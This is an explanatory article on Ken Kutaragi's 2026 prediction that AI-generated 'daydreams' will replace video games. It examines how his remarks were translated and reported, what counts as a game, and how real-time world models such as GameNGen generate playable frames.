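# Ken Kutaragi's prediction that AI daydreams will replace video games

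## What Ken Kutaragi predicted in October 2026

Ken Kutaragi, the engineer who led the creation of the PlayStation, predicted in an interview that artificial intelligence will generate video and music at the speed of today's game consoles by about 2028 or 2029. The Japanese games site 4Gamer published the interview on 6 October 2026. He said that all content will then change and that imagining things will itself become content. He expects the market to grow about a hundredfold, at which point "it won't even be called a game anymore". The word "daydreams" comes from a GamesRadar+ headline of 9 October, *PlayStation creator turned AI CEO Ken Kutaragi predicts AI daydreams will replace video games*.

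### Kutaragi's career

Kutaragi is 76 and joined Sony in 1975. The PlayStation grew out of a failed alliance with Nintendo. The two companies had planned a hybrid console with a Nintendo cartridge slot and a CD drive, and Sony's engineers were showing it off the night before the companies were due to present it at the CES trade show. The next day, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Farewell, Father*, Nintendo's American chairman, Howard Lincoln, announced on stage a partnership with the European electronics firm Philips instead.

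Sony continued alone. Kutaragi's team was all engineers until February 1993, when Shuhei Yoshida joined as its first non-technical member, Yoshida recalls in PlayStation Blog's *All Good Things*. Most Sony executives "were fiercely opposed" to the project, Kutaragi told the news agency AFP three decades later, because they feared it would damage the company's reputation as a maker of high-end electronics at a time when people saw game consoles as children's toys. The first PlayStation went on sale on 3 December 1994, according to Fortune (2024), which carried the AFP interview.

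He also led the development of the PlayStation 2 and PlayStation 3, and was chief operating officer of Sony as a whole from 2003 to 2005. He retired from the company in 2007. Since then he has sat on the boards of several Japanese firms, including the online retailer Rakuten, and served as dean of information science at Kindai University. In March 2026, Game Republic, a trade body for game developers in the north of England, listed him as chief executive of Ascent Robotics and president and chief executive of Cyber AI Entertainment. Ascent is a startup that builds AI-driven software and machines, and Cyber AI Entertainment appears to be a consultancy that helps other companies build AI. GamesRadar+ pointed out that he therefore has a business stake in the technology he was talking about.

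### From the panel to the headlines

Kutaragi made the remarks during a run of public appearances that began on 29 September 2026, when Japan's University of Electro-Communications held the opening ceremony of its Creative Entertainment Research and Education Center (CEREC). *PlayStationの父”久夛良木健氏“が登壇、これからゲームを作る若い世代に「好奇心を絶やさない」ことを語る* (anymo, 2026) reports that the university had founded the centre in January for research and teaching across AI, virtual reality, robotics and related fields, with games at the core. Kutaragi, a graduate of the university and a special visiting professor there, shared the day's first panel with its president.

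On stage, Kutaragi talked mostly about history and the kind of people the industry will need. He said games are only now reaching their "tipping point", according to 高村 (2026) in *久夛良木健氏が語る、AI時代に求められる人間*, a report for the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp. In an English account, *PlayStation creator Ken Kutaragi says modern games are at a turning point*, Amber V (2026) adds that he put the software market alone at $186 billion, more than film, television or music, but declined to call the industry mature. He also told the students never to lose their curiosity. Amber V's account does not mention 2028, 2029 or the idea of imagination as content.

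GamesRadar+ places the prediction at "a recent university panel", which is almost certainly a mistake. Đorđe P (2026), in *PlayStation creator Ken Kutaragi suggests the video game industry hasn't caught up*, written for the site Automaton on 15 October, translated the same passage and traced it to a follow-up interview with 4Gamer dated 6 October. 4Gamer had covered the panel a week earlier in a separate article, 大陸新秩序 (2026), *PSの生みの親・久夛良木 健氏が「好奇心」の重要性を説いた，電気通信大学 エンタテインメント創造研究教育センター オープニングセレモニー*, whose headline is about curiosity. GamesRadar+ got the quotation second-hand, in machine translation, through a site called Power Up Gaming, so the two 4Gamer articles may have been confused along the way. The correction matters a little for how to read the prediction, because Kutaragi made it in conversation with a journalist and not as the thesis of his talk.

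GameBusiness.jp also interviewed him after the panel and published the interview on 8 October. The article, *PSの父”久夛良木健氏が見据える「次の世界」* (高村, 2026), is the fullest statement of what he wants AI to do for people who make games.

Kutaragi gave another interview to Christopher Dring of the trade publication The Game Business. It was out by 23 October, the date of Parlons Jeux's *Ken Kutaragi alerte sur la fin possible de l'ère des consoles*, although GamesRadar+'s *PlayStation creator says "the age may be coming where we don't need any consoles"* still described it as new on 25 November. The interview probably came from a conference in Middlesbrough, England, on 14–16 October, for which Game Republic had announced an on-stage conversation between Kutaragi and Dring.

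### Engines, frames and generative AI

Kutaragi expects the way consoles produce pictures to change. An ordinary video game now runs on a game engine, the program that keeps track of the game's world, applies its rules and draws the picture. The engine works from the game state, the stored facts of the game at one moment, such as where each character stands, how much health it has left and what it is carrying.

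When a player presses the jump button, the engine gives the character an upward speed. It applies the game's rule for gravity to work out where the character will be a fraction of a second later, checks whether a ceiling is in the way, and records the new position in the game state. Then it draws the scene from the player's point of view as a still picture, called a frame, and starts on the next one. The frames follow each other so quickly that the player sees a smooth jump.

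The frame rate is the number of pictures shown per second. Console games commonly run at 30 or 60 frames per second, which gives the engine about 33 or 17 milliseconds, respectively, to finish each frame. If it takes longer, the motion stutters and the controls feel sluggish.

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video after learning from examples. A video model, for instance, trains on many clips, some of which show people jumping, and learns to produce a plausible picture of a jump without anyone programming a rule for gravity. Usually the user types a description and waits for a finished clip. The wait is acceptable for someone making a film, but it would make a game unplayable, because the next picture depends on a button the player has not pressed yet.

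The terms "real-time" and "same speed" make Kutaragi's forecast demanding. The AI would have to generate pictures and sound while the user acts, within roughly the few dozen milliseconds that a game engine has today.

### Why he thinks games have stalled

Kutaragi's argument starts with the 1990s, when, by his account, games drove progress in the rest of computing. Early home computers could show about 16 colours, and games built their scenes from sprites, flat images that the machine moved around the screen. Only military flight simulators and Silicon Graphics workstations, which cost tens of millions of yen, could produce three-dimensional graphics that responded immediately to a user. He told the panel that around 1990, people doubted a home machine could do the same.

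The PlayStation did it within a few years. Kutaragi's favourite example is the racing game Ridge Racer. According to 高村, the arcade version needed three circuit boards, each 30 to 40 centimetres across, with about 200 chips on them. Sony got the game running on a home console that sold for 39,800 yen, which Kutaragi called a victory for algorithms. He said nobody was more surprised than Silicon Graphics. He also stressed that the machine had to respond to the player's input in real time as well as display three-dimensional images. In the 4Gamer interview, he cited two early 3D fighting games, Virtua Fighter and Battle Arena Toshinden, as examples of how fast game technology once moved.

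The new prediction seems to follow the same pattern as this history, which Kutaragi saw up close. In both, a way of making images is at first too slow or too expensive to respond to a player at home, and games turn into something else once it becomes fast and cheap.

He argues that the pace has slowed since then. After he left Sony, people from the PC industry moved into the console business, and the PlayStation became much more like a PC. He grants that this had advantages but does not think it moved the technology forward. Despite all the money and time now spent on games, he sees only "slightly better shaders, or NPCs that can speak a bit more", in Đorđe P's translation. (A shader is a small program that computes how light and surfaces look, and an NPC is a non-player character, controlled by the game.) Compared to AI, he said, it feels as if there is no progress at all.

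He made a different complaint on the panel. In Amber V's account, he acknowledged that games had grown in scale and improved graphically but said their content had stagnated, with studios still creating it in basically the same way as on the original PlayStation project. One complaint is about technology and the other about ideas, and a person could accept either without the other. His prediction combines the two, because a new way of producing images is supposed to change what counts as content.

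Kutaragi offered no measurements to support his charge about technology, and the 1990s are a hard decade to match. Games could move from flat sprites to three-dimensional worlds only once, and almost any later improvement looks small beside that change. Even if game graphics have almost stopped improving, that alone is no reason to think generative AI will replace them. His argument also needs the premise that AI is advancing quickly and in a direction games can use.

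To show how fast AI is advancing, Kutaragi points to the chipmakers. Nvidia and AMD both worked with Sony on the PlayStation and have since moved into AI, which he considers far more advanced technology that the games industry has hardly touched. But in remarks to GameWatch, another Japanese outlet, he compared the AI of 2026 to a newborn baby, saying that it answers instantly but draws only on information people accumulated in the past. He thinks the future depends on people who can grow alongside AI and make something new with it.

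Kutaragi says more about the direction in his GameBusiness.jp interview, much of it about how studios work. A team of ten can change its mind halfway through a project, but a team of hundreds or thousands needs layers of managers and has to follow a plan fixed long before. He told 高村 he would use AI "thoroughly", as a partner that works alongside him in real time and does the work of ten or even a hundred people.

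As an example of this already happening, he cited very short drama series from producers in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, in which AI generates everything, including characters and backgrounds. The producers release several storylines, see which ones leave viewers wanting the next episode, then revise and try again. He conceded that viewers cannot steer the drama as players steer a game, but said the producers' exchange with the AI is interactive. None of it is generated in real time yet, but he expects that to change in two years. After that, he thinks, ten or twenty people will eventually be able to make AAA games, the big-budget productions whose sequels now take years.

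Two years from autumn 2026 is autumn 2028, which fits the early end of the range Kutaragi gave 4Gamer. It is less clear whose forecast that range is. In both English translations, he says "it's predicted" that real-time generation will match consoles by then, without saying who predicted it. He referred to research going on behind the scenes, and he may have been repeating what people in the field had told him or giving his own estimate impersonally.

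In the interview with Dring, Kutaragi extended his argument to hardware. He said Sony had moved to a PC-like design with the PlayStation 4 to make life easier for developers, and that this had worked, but that a PC now costs as much as a car. AI services such as Google's Gemini do their computing on distant servers, so users don't need a powerful machine at home. Parlons Jeux quotes him as asking why anyone should persist with the expensive route. He said an age without consoles may be coming and called that a danger, but made clear that he was not speaking for Sony's games division. GamesRadar+ reports that he imagines "some lightweight platform" in their place that will be neither a console nor a smartphone.

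## What "daydreams" and "replace" mean in the prediction

Kutaragi's quoted remarks contain neither "daydreams" nor "replace". Both words come from a GamesRadar+ headline by the reporter Dustin Bailey. "Daydreams" is probably a good equivalent of what Kutaragi said in Japanese. "Replace" goes further than anything in the quotations, and whether it is fair depends on what the word means and what counts as a game.

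### The Japanese behind "daydreams"

The key sentence has two English versions. GamesRadar+ quoted a DeepL translation, "Imagining things will become content itself", and warned that it might miss some nuance. Đorđe P's version is "Fantasizing itself will become a type of content". The two versions of the preceding sentence differ more. In the DeepL translation, "communication and imagination" will become content, while Đorđe P's version has "delusions" instead of "imagination".

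The two versions give quite different impressions of the future Kutaragi has in mind, because most English speakers think well of imagination and badly of delusions. Both could be translations of a single Japanese word, *mōsō* (妄想), which means a fantasy, a daydream or a delusion, depending on context. Psychiatrists use it for a false belief that a patient holds despite the evidence, as in *higai mōsō*, a delusion of persecution. The word is much lighter in ordinary conversation, where someone who spends a train journey imagining a romance with the stranger opposite might laugh and call it *mōsō*, meaning that the fantasy was self-indulgent and a little embarrassing.

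Japanese also has a more neutral word for imagination, *sōzō* (想像), which a translator would have had little reason to render as "delusions". Neither English article prints the original Japanese, so *mōsō* is an inference from Đorđe P's wording. The GameBusiness.jp interview by 高村 offers some support, as one of its headings is 妄想が実現できる時代へ, "toward an age when *mōsō* can come true". The heading is the site's wording rather than a quotation, but its writer evidently thought the word suited Kutaragi's view of the future.

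If the inference is right, Bailey's "daydreams" is closer to the everyday sense of *mōsō* than either "imagination" or "delusions". But "AI daydreams" could mislead, because it sounds as if the AI does the dreaming. Japanese sentences often leave out the subject, and neither translation makes clear who will be fantasizing, but the remark makes most sense if a person supplies the fantasy and the AI turns it into pictures and sound.

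The headline also leaves out communication, which comes before fantasy in both translations. Kutaragi may have meant conversations with other people or with AI characters. People daydream alone, so the entertainment he has in mind may be more sociable than the headline suggests.

### What he said would happen to games

In the quotations, games turn into something else and are no longer called games. The machine translation has "AI will transform games into entertainment", which is puzzling because games are already entertainment. Đorđe P's version, in which AI lets games become a kind of entertainment that could "change human sensibilities", makes better sense. Neither version mentions a rival product that drives games off the market.

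In Kutaragi's prediction, games lose their name only if the market grows a hundredfold, from over 30 trillion yen to around 3,000 trillion. He said this "might" happen and gave no date for it. He gave 2028 or 2029 as the date for faster generation and a change in "all content". Combining the two remarks wrongly suggests he predicted that games will be gone by the end of the decade.

GamesRadar+ softened its summary of Kutaragi's October prediction within seven weeks. In its November article on Kutaragi and consoles, it wrote that AI daydreams "could replace video games someday". In the interview that article covers, he thought people might stop needing consoles. Someone can give up a console and still play games, just as people gave up their DVD players and still watched films.

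Kutaragi expects platforms to "melt completely into the net", according to 高村 (2026), in *「プレイステーションの父」久夛良木健氏が見据える「次の世界」*, a version of the GameBusiness.jp interview on the site Media Innovation. This prediction, too, is about how games reach people. 高村 also reports that when the interviewer called Kutaragi's forecast of big-budget games from teams of ten or twenty quite possible, he answered that it was more than possible and that things would go that way. His insistence suggests he did not think games were about to disappear.

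### Games, make-believe and daydreams

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known short definition of playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978): "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In golf, for example, the quickest way to get the ball in the hole would be to carry it over and drop it in. The rules require golfers to hit it with a club instead, and they accept this restriction because without it there would be no golf. Suits's full definition has four parts: a goal, permitted means, rules that exclude more efficient means, and a willingness to follow those rules for the sake of the activity they make possible.

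Jesper Juul, a Danish video game researcher, proposed a longer definition in *Half-Real* (2005). In his definition, a game has fixed rules and a measurable outcome that can vary, and some outcomes count as better than others. The player tries to influence the outcome and cares about it, feeling happy after winning and unhappy after losing. Players can also choose whether the outcome has consequences in real life, as when friends decide whether to play poker for money.

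Make-believe need not have any of these goals or scores. The French sociologist Roger Caillois, in *Les jeux et les hommes* (1958), thought that play was generally either rule-bound, like chess, or make-believe. For a child who pretends to be a pilot, the feeling of acting "as if" takes the place of rules. Most video games do not fit this division, because they have both rules and make-believe. Juul's title refers to this combination, in which the player really wins or loses but the dragon is fictional.

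In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), the philosopher Kendall Walton describes children in a wood who agree that every tree stump is a bear. A stump hidden in a thicket is also a bear in the game, even though no child has noticed it, and a child who stumbles on it gets a surprise. Walton calls objects like the stumps props. A prop makes things true in the fiction regardless of what the players are thinking, so they can discover facts about their own make-believe and be wrong about it.

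The psychologist Jerome Singer, who helped make daydreaming a subject for experiments in the 1960s, described it as a shift of attention away from the task or surroundings and toward a private sequence of thoughts. Later psychologists often call it mind-wandering, or thought that is independent of what the person is currently perceiving. The psychologist Eric Klinger argued that daydreams mostly follow people's current concerns, such as an unfinished job or a quarrel. *Mōsō* in the everyday sense covers the more extravagant daydreams, and most of the rest would be too dull to sell as entertainment.

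### Four examples

These definitions come apart on activities that resemble what Kutaragi describes.

| Activity | Game for Suits? | Game for Juul? | Make-believe? | Daydream? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft's creative mode | Only if the player adds a challenge | Borderline | Yes | No |
| Tabletop role-playing | Yes | Borderline | Yes | No |
| AI role-play chat | Seldom | Usually not | Yes | No, but close |
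| Video of one's own fantasy | No | No | Yes | No, though it began as one |

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up and stack blocks. In survival mode they have to find materials and fend off monsters. Creative mode removes the obstacles that Suits thinks make a game, by giving players an endless supply of every block, letting them fly and protecting them from monsters and hunger. A player who sets out to build a cathedral there has a goal but no obstacle except the work of building. If she limits herself to an hour or to one kind of stone, she is playing a game again. In Juul's terms, creative mode has fixed rules but no outcome that counts as winning. He treats the city-building program SimCity as a borderline case for the same reason.

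Yet almost everybody calls creative mode a game. It comes inside one of the best-selling video games ever made, people play it on the same machines, and they would find it odd to say they had stopped gaming because they had switched modes. Kutaragi's remark was about what people will call the new entertainment. People already use the word "game" for something that philosophers might exclude, and they could extend it to the new entertainment too.

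In a tabletop role-playing session, a few people say what their characters attempt. One of them, the game master, describes the world and decides what happens, often using dice. Play may go on for years with no winner. Suits included tabletop role-playing among what he called open games, in which the players aim to keep the play going. Juul counts it as a borderline case because the game master can change the rules along the way.

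In his essay *Inhabited Narrative*, Jeff Gomez, who designs fictional worlds for franchises such as Halo and Avatar, places these games alongside childhood make-believe as perhaps the deepest way of taking part in a story. He points out that a decision made in one evening can bring down a kingdom, and that the game master writes it down so that the kingdom is still gone the following week. Players also face obstacles to getting what they wish for. Someone who wants to kill the dragon has to convince the game master, roll well enough and deal with what the other players do in the meantime.

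An AI role-play chat keeps much of this form and removes most of the resistance. The user types what a character says or does, and a language model (an AI system that produces text) replies as the narrator or as another character. Gomez mentions Latitude's service AI Dungeon, which builds fantasy or science-fiction worlds in response to what the user types. If a dragon defeats the user's character, the user can usually ask for a different reply or type that the dragon was asleep. Users who have a goal and decide to accept whatever the model gives them are still playing a game in Suits's sense, but they have to enforce that decision themselves because the system seldom does.

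The chat is also the closest of the four to daydreaming. The user is often alone, the story follows her wishes, and there is no score to interrupt it. But she is reading and typing, and the replies, which come from outside her head, work as props. If the model has the innkeeper mention a missing daughter, the innkeeper has one until the user changes the story, even though the daughter wasn't her idea.

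The last example is a video that an AI system makes from someone's description of a fantasy. Juul's definition of games excludes films because the viewer can't influence the outcome, and the person can't influence this video once it starts. It is still a prop for make-believe in Walton's sense, as any film is. If the system generates the video while the person directs it, she does have influence, and the activity becomes much more like creative mode. Influence alone doesn't make it a game, because the activity doesn't have to include any obstacles.

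None of the four is a daydream, and neither is anything else an AI could show on a screen. To turn a daydream into content, someone has to make it into a prop outside the head, and this changes what is in it. The French philosopher Alain challenged people who said they could picture the Panthéon in Paris to count its columns, an example that Jean-Paul Sartre took up in *L'Imaginaire* (1940). Most people can't, because a mental picture of a building with columns needn't have any particular number of them. A video has to show a particular number, so the AI would supply one, along with the faces in the crowd, the weather, and thousands of other details the person never imagined.

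Kutaragi's future is therefore better described as make-believe with props that an AI produces on request. Unlike a daydreamer, who gets exactly what she imagines, however vague, someone watching a generated version gets a specific scene that may surprise or disappoint her. People enjoy games and stories partly for their surprises, so this could make Kutaragi's future more attractive.

### Three senses of "replace"

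An authored game is one whose makers fixed its rules and content before anyone played it. Most commercial video games are authored. Minecraft is a partial exception because a program generates a new landscape for each world, though the makers wrote that program and the rules. The claim that AI daydreams will replace games is most naturally read as being about authored games, and it could mean three things.

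Authored games could die out, as silent films did. Studios would stop releasing authored games, and only collectors and historians would play the old ones. Hollywood studios had all but stopped making silent films within about three years of *The Jazz Singer* (1927), the first feature film with stretches of synchronised speech.

Authored games could also survive as a minority taste, like radio drama, which the BBC still broadcasts decades after television arrived. On Kutaragi's figures, if the market grew from about 30 trillion yen to 3,000 trillion and authored games kept all their current customers, their share would fall to about 1 per cent. Some people could call that replacement, even though game studios might not notice any difference.

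A wider medium could instead absorb video games, as television news absorbed the cinema newsreel. People would still make rules, characters and stories, but players would meet them inside a generated world that also contained conversation, music and video, and it would be hard to say where the game ended. Gomez imagines something like this, a fictional world with many ways in, including adaptive games, theatre, audio drama and live events. Conversational AI would connect them and remember what each visitor had done. Authors would shift from deciding what happens towards defining the possibilities. He writes that authorship "has not been replaced by generative systems" but has become part of the infrastructure.

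Gomez runs a company that designs such worlds, and his essay is a vision, not a study of audience behavior. The change he describes is smaller for games than for films or novels, because a game designer already decides what can happen and leaves the rest to the player.

Absorption is also the sense that best fits Kutaragi's remarks. He said that AI would transform games, that the name would disappear and that platforms would melt into the network. He told 高村 that Japan's strength lies in creating intellectual property, which in this business mostly means characters and fictional worlds that a company owns and can reuse. That advice makes sense if people's fantasies will often be about characters somebody else invented, as fans' fantasies already are, but it would be odd if the industry's customers were about to make up everything for themselves.

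### The argument in steps

Kutaragi did not present his prediction as a formal argument. To reach the conclusion in the headline, one needs four premises:

1. By 2028 or 2029, AI will generate pictures and sound as fast as today's consoles do.
2. Anyone will then be able to turn what they imagine into an experience.
3. People will prefer these experiences to authored games.
4. The experiences will not be games.

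Kutaragi stated premise 1, or at least passed it on. Premise 2 is a reasonable reading of his line about fantasy becoming content, but it does not follow from premise 1. A system could produce 60 pictures per second and still fail to show what the person had in mind, or lose track of the castle as soon as she turned away. Speed also isn't always necessary. Text role-play doesn't use pictures, and someone who only wants to watch her fantasy can wait a few minutes for it. She needs console speed if she wants to move around inside the fantasy and have it respond.

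The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which does not appear in the quotations. The hundredfold market comes closest to it, because somebody would have to spend that money. But the new customers could be people who have never bought a game, and current players might carry on as before.

*The Grasshopper* contains an argument against premise 3. Suits imagined a utopia in which telepathically operated machines supply everything anyone wants. He concluded that game-playing would be the one activity left, since all other effort would be pointless and only games require unnecessary obstacles. Suits was thinking more of houses and meals than of fantasies, but the same reasoning applies to both. If part of what people enjoy in a game is not getting what they want straight away, a machine that grants every wish leaves that part out.

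The popularity of creative mode is some evidence on the other side. Many players are happy to build without obstacles, at least some of the time, and Caillois was surely right that pretending is a pleasure of its own. A world that AI generates for one person might also offer something authored worlds cannot, because it could record her victories and change in response. Gomez points out that in online games with millions of players, thousands of people have each defeated the same dark lord, and the world stays as it was. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about how many people prefer each of these pleasures, and how often, so a definition of a game can't settle it.

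Premise 4 conflates the distinction between authored and generated entertainment with the distinction between games and everything else. A generated experience can be a game. A user could ask for a castle with a locked gate, a limited supply of arrows and a guard who can't be persuaded, and the system could enforce those limits. If most people asked for experiences like this, AI might replace authored games and still leave the world with more games than ever. Premise 4 would then be false, and the headline would be right only about authored games.

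If premise 4 is true, however, it weakens the case for replacement, because the less the new entertainment resembles a game, the less likely it is to satisfy people who want one. Novels, films and games have coexisted for decades because they offer different things. They still compete for people's free time, so a new pastime could take hours away from games without resembling them, as social media has done to television. But premise 3 would then explain the decline, and premise 4 would affect only what people call the activity.

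Whether all this would be good is a separate judgement. Someone could accept all four premises and dread the result, or welcome the idea of living out their fantasies but think it will take another thirty years. Bailey wrote in the October article that Kutaragi "seems to believe" it would be good, and his headline makes clear that Bailey doesn't. That reading of Kutaragi is plausible, given how warmly he talks about AI as a partner, but the quoted passages predict a change in human sensibilities without calling it an improvement. Kutaragi was less cheerful about the possible end of consoles.

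## How AI generates a playable world frame by frame

Premise 1 requires an AI that produces pictures at console speed, and premise 2 requires pictures that match what someone imagines. The technology closest to meeting both requirements is the world model, an AI model that predicts what a world will look like next, given its past and the user's actions. Since 2024, some world models have run fast enough to play, though they work quite differently from a game engine and go wrong in different ways.

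### Two loops

A game engine repeatedly updates its stored game state and draws a picture from it. If the player unlocks a chest and walks away, the engine keeps a record that the chest is unlocked for the rest of the game, even when the chest is off the screen.

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop mathematically. A game has a set of possible states and a set of actions. A transition rule, p(s | a, s′), gives the probability that the game moves from state s′ to state s when the player takes action a. A separate function turns the state into a picture. In the 1993 shooter DOOM, the state is the contents of the program's working memory, the actions are key presses, and the function is the drawing code. The screen never shows the whole state, so a locked chest and an unlocked one can look the same.

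A world model can leave out the state and predict the pictures directly. If x stands for a frame and a for an action, it learns the probability

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

which is how likely each possible next frame is, given all the frames and actions so far. During play, the model produces one frame from this distribution, adds it to the history and repeats the process. The model has to learn from recordings that a key makes a difference.

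In principle, a model can manage without the missing state, because the full history of frames usually contains the same information. If the player turned the key four minutes ago, the frames from that moment show it. But the computation needed for standard attention, the operation that relates frames to one another, grows with the square of the sequence's length, as Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *The Past Frames the Future*. Ten times the history takes about a hundred times the computation. Most systems therefore use only a window of recent frames, and once the frames showing the key have dropped out of it, a model without some other form of memory has no record of the event. *AlayaWorld* (2026) acknowledges that its 15-billion-parameter world model captures only the visible consequences of an object's state.

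### From key press to picture

Valevski and colleagues, mainly at Google, built GameNGen (pronounced "game engine"), a world model that ran DOOM. Most later systems follow much the same steps.

The system first compresses each frame. A frame of 320 by 256 pixels contains 245,760 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A network called an encoder turns each block of eight by eight pixels into four numbers, which leaves 5,120. Researchers call this compressed version a latent. The remaining work takes far less computation on latents than it would on pixels.

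The model also needs the player's actions. GameNGen is adapted from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that normally takes a written description. Valevski and colleagues replaced the text input with the player's recent key presses, converting each key into a list of numbers learned in training. They also supplied the latents of recent frames.

The new frame comes from diffusion, a method that makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program takes the latent x of a real frame and mixes it with random noise ε:

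z = (1 − s)x + sε

When s is 0 the picture is clean, and when s is 1 only noise remains. The model receives z, the value of s, the recent frames and the key presses, and learns to predict the difference v = ε − x. (This recent version is called flow matching; GameNGen weighted the picture and the noise a little differently.) With a perfect prediction, one subtraction would recover the clean picture, because z − sv = x.

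During play, the model has no real frame to start from, so it starts from pure noise, which is compatible with many different frames. If a monster might step left or right, the prediction with the smallest average error is a blend that shows a faint monster on each side. The model therefore removes only part of the noise in each run of the network, called a pass, and then runs again on the cleaner result. Once an early pass has moved the picture closer to one of the two outcomes, later passes can sharpen it. Image generators usually need dozens of passes.

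A second network, the decoder, turns the finished latent back into pixels. Stable Diffusion's decoder smudged small details, particularly in the health and ammunition bar at the bottom of DOOM's screen, so Valevski and colleagues retrained it on frames from the game. The new latent then joins the recent frames, the oldest drops out, and the loop starts again with the next key press.

### What GameNGen achieved

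GameNGen needed an enormous number of frames matched with the keys that produced them. The researchers could not record human players on that scale, so they trained a separate AI agent to play DOOM by trial and error. They aimed for varied play that resembled a person's, rather than the usual high score, and recorded the agent throughout its training, including its first random key presses. They then trained GameNGen on 70 million examples from these recordings.

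GameNGen ran at 20 frames per second on a single TPU, a Google chip for AI, at 320 by 240 pixels. Valevski and colleagues measured picture quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares a predicted frame with the real one pixel by pixel. It is 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE), where 255 is the largest value a pixel can have and MSE is the average squared error. GameNGen scored 29.43 decibels, a typical error of about 9 out of 255, which is similar to a heavily compressed JPEG.

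For that test, the researchers supplied real past frames before each prediction. When GameNGen ran on its own output, its frames soon diverged from the real game's because small differences in movement speed added up. The picture still looked like DOOM, but the player was in a slightly different place.

Ten people also watched short clips of GameNGen next to clips of the real game and tried to pick out the real one. They were right 58 per cent of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60 per cent with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50. With three-second clips from sessions that had already run for five to ten minutes, they were right exactly half the time. This is good evidence that the pictures did not decay, but weaker evidence that GameNGen could pass for DOOM, because the raters did not play and three seconds is too short to leave a room and check whether it is the same on return.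 Valevski and colleagues, who knew GameNGen's weaknesses, could often tell it from the real game within a few seconds of play.

GameNGen generated each new frame using only the last 64, a little over three seconds of play. The game still stayed consistent for minutes, partly because DOOM shows so much of its state on the screen. The ammunition count is always displayed, for example, so the model could copy it from earlier frames. For anything off the screen, the model relied on patterns in the recordings it was trained on, which could produce errors. If a player kept shooting at nothing, GameNGen might add an enemy, because the agent that played the recorded games had usually fired when an enemy was there.

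A longer window of past frames barely helped. In a comparison of less fully trained versions, the quality score rose from 20.94 decibels with one past frame to 22.03 with two, but only to 22.36 with 64. An average like this can hide the rare moments when something from a minute ago matters a great deal, such as when a player notices that a door has moved.

The recordings also limited GameNGen. Even by the end of training, the agent had not visited every part of DOOM, and GameNGen behaved wrongly in the places the agent had missed. GameNGen also offered no easy way to make a new game. It showed that a neural network could do the work of an engine for a game that people had already designed and an agent had played at length, but a daydream may go somewhere that no recording covers.

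### Why errors build up

In the usual form of training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each frame from real past frames. During play, it predicts from frames it has generated itself. A slight discolouration in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, and the model was not trained on discoloured input. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) describes how small flaws can grow until the whole video collapses. Valevski and colleagues demonstrated this with a player who was standing still. Without a remedy, the picture deteriorated rapidly after 20 to 30 frames, or less than two seconds of play.

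A simplified calculation shows why the decay is so fast. If each frame passes on 1.1 times the error it inherited, the original error grows more than a hundredfold in 50 frames. A playable model has to keep that multiplier below one. With a multiplier of 0.9, even if each frame added a small error of its own, the total would level off at ten times the size of that small error.

To keep GameNGen's output from deteriorating, Valevski and colleagues added varying amounts of random noise to the past frames during training and gave the model the noise level as an input. The target was still a clean next frame, so the model learned to correct flaws in those frames instead of copying them. In a test on 512 stretches of play, a version without this training deteriorated after 10 to 20 frames, while the version with it stayed stable for all 64 frames measured.

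Random noise only roughly approximates a model's real mistakes, which tend to be things like a wall that is slightly too green. Later methods have tried to match those mistakes more closely. *Next Forcing* (2026) contrasts Diffusion Forcing, which gives each frame its own level of noise, with Self Forcing, in which the model trains on frames it generated itself. Self Forcing directly addresses the mismatch between training and generation, but *Rolling Forcing* (2025) reports that severe errors still accumulate once a video runs longer than the training sequences. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), colours shift and details blur even without the mismatch, so it cannot be the only cause. Researchers have slowed the decay a great deal since 2024 but have not stopped it, which matters more for a game that someone plays all evening than for a one-minute clip.

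### How many passes fit into a frame

On GameNGen's chip, each pass through the model took 10 milliseconds, and decoding the frame took another 10. GameNGen used four passes per frame, so each frame took 50 milliseconds and the game ran at 20 frames per second. Running at 30 frames per second would leave 33.3 milliseconds per frame, enough for decoding and two passes. At 60 frames per second, the 16.7 milliseconds available would be too short for decoding and even one pass.

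The table repeats the calculation for faster hardware, on the assumption that decoding always takes as long as one pass.

| Time for one pass | Passes at 60 frames per second | Passes at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0 | 2 |
| 5 ms | 2 | 5 |
| 2 ms | 7 | 15 |

Halving the frame rate more than doubles the number of passes the model can run per frame, because decoding happens only once per frame. A sharper picture reduces that number, because a larger latent makes each pass slower.

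Valevski and colleagues found that four passes produced no loss of quality compared with 20 or more. They suspected that four were enough because DOOM's images vary little and the previous frames almost determine the next one. Other designs are far slower. Microsoft's game model WHAM, for example, takes minutes to generate a few frames, according to *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026).

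The main way to reduce the number of passes is distillation, in which a fast model learns to do in one or two passes what a slower model does in many. GameNGen's picture-quality score with a single pass was 25.47 decibels before distillation and 31.10 after, compared with 32.58 for four passes. The distilled version could run at 50 frames per second, but the researchers preferred the four-pass version for its better picture.

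Distilling a modern video model is harder, because most of these models generate all the frames of a clip together. Frame 10 can depend on frame 50, which doesn't exist yet when someone is playing live. *Causal Forcing++* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a student model that has only past frames produces blurry ones when it imitates a teacher that also has future frames. The same noisy frame can lead to several clean ones, depending on what comes later. Because the student lacks the later frames, it learns the average of the possible clean ones.

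Zhao and colleagues' method starts with a teacher model that uses only past frames. The teacher takes one small step from a noisy frame to a slightly cleaner one, and the student learns to predict the same finished frame from both. If its predictions agree for every pair of neighbouring noise levels, they agree all the way from pure noise to the clean picture, so the student can make the jump in one step. An earlier method, Causal Forcing, ran the teacher through about 48 steps for every training example. Zhao and colleagues cut the processor time for this stage from about 11,600 hours to 2,900. In the last stage, the student generates sequences from its own output and learns to make them more like the teacher's, which also trains it to handle its own errors.

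There is still a tradeoff between speed and stability. With fewer passes, each prediction has a larger error. Generating one frame at a time instead of several together lets the model respond sooner, but it then feeds its output back more often. Zhao and colleagues found that the two effects compound.

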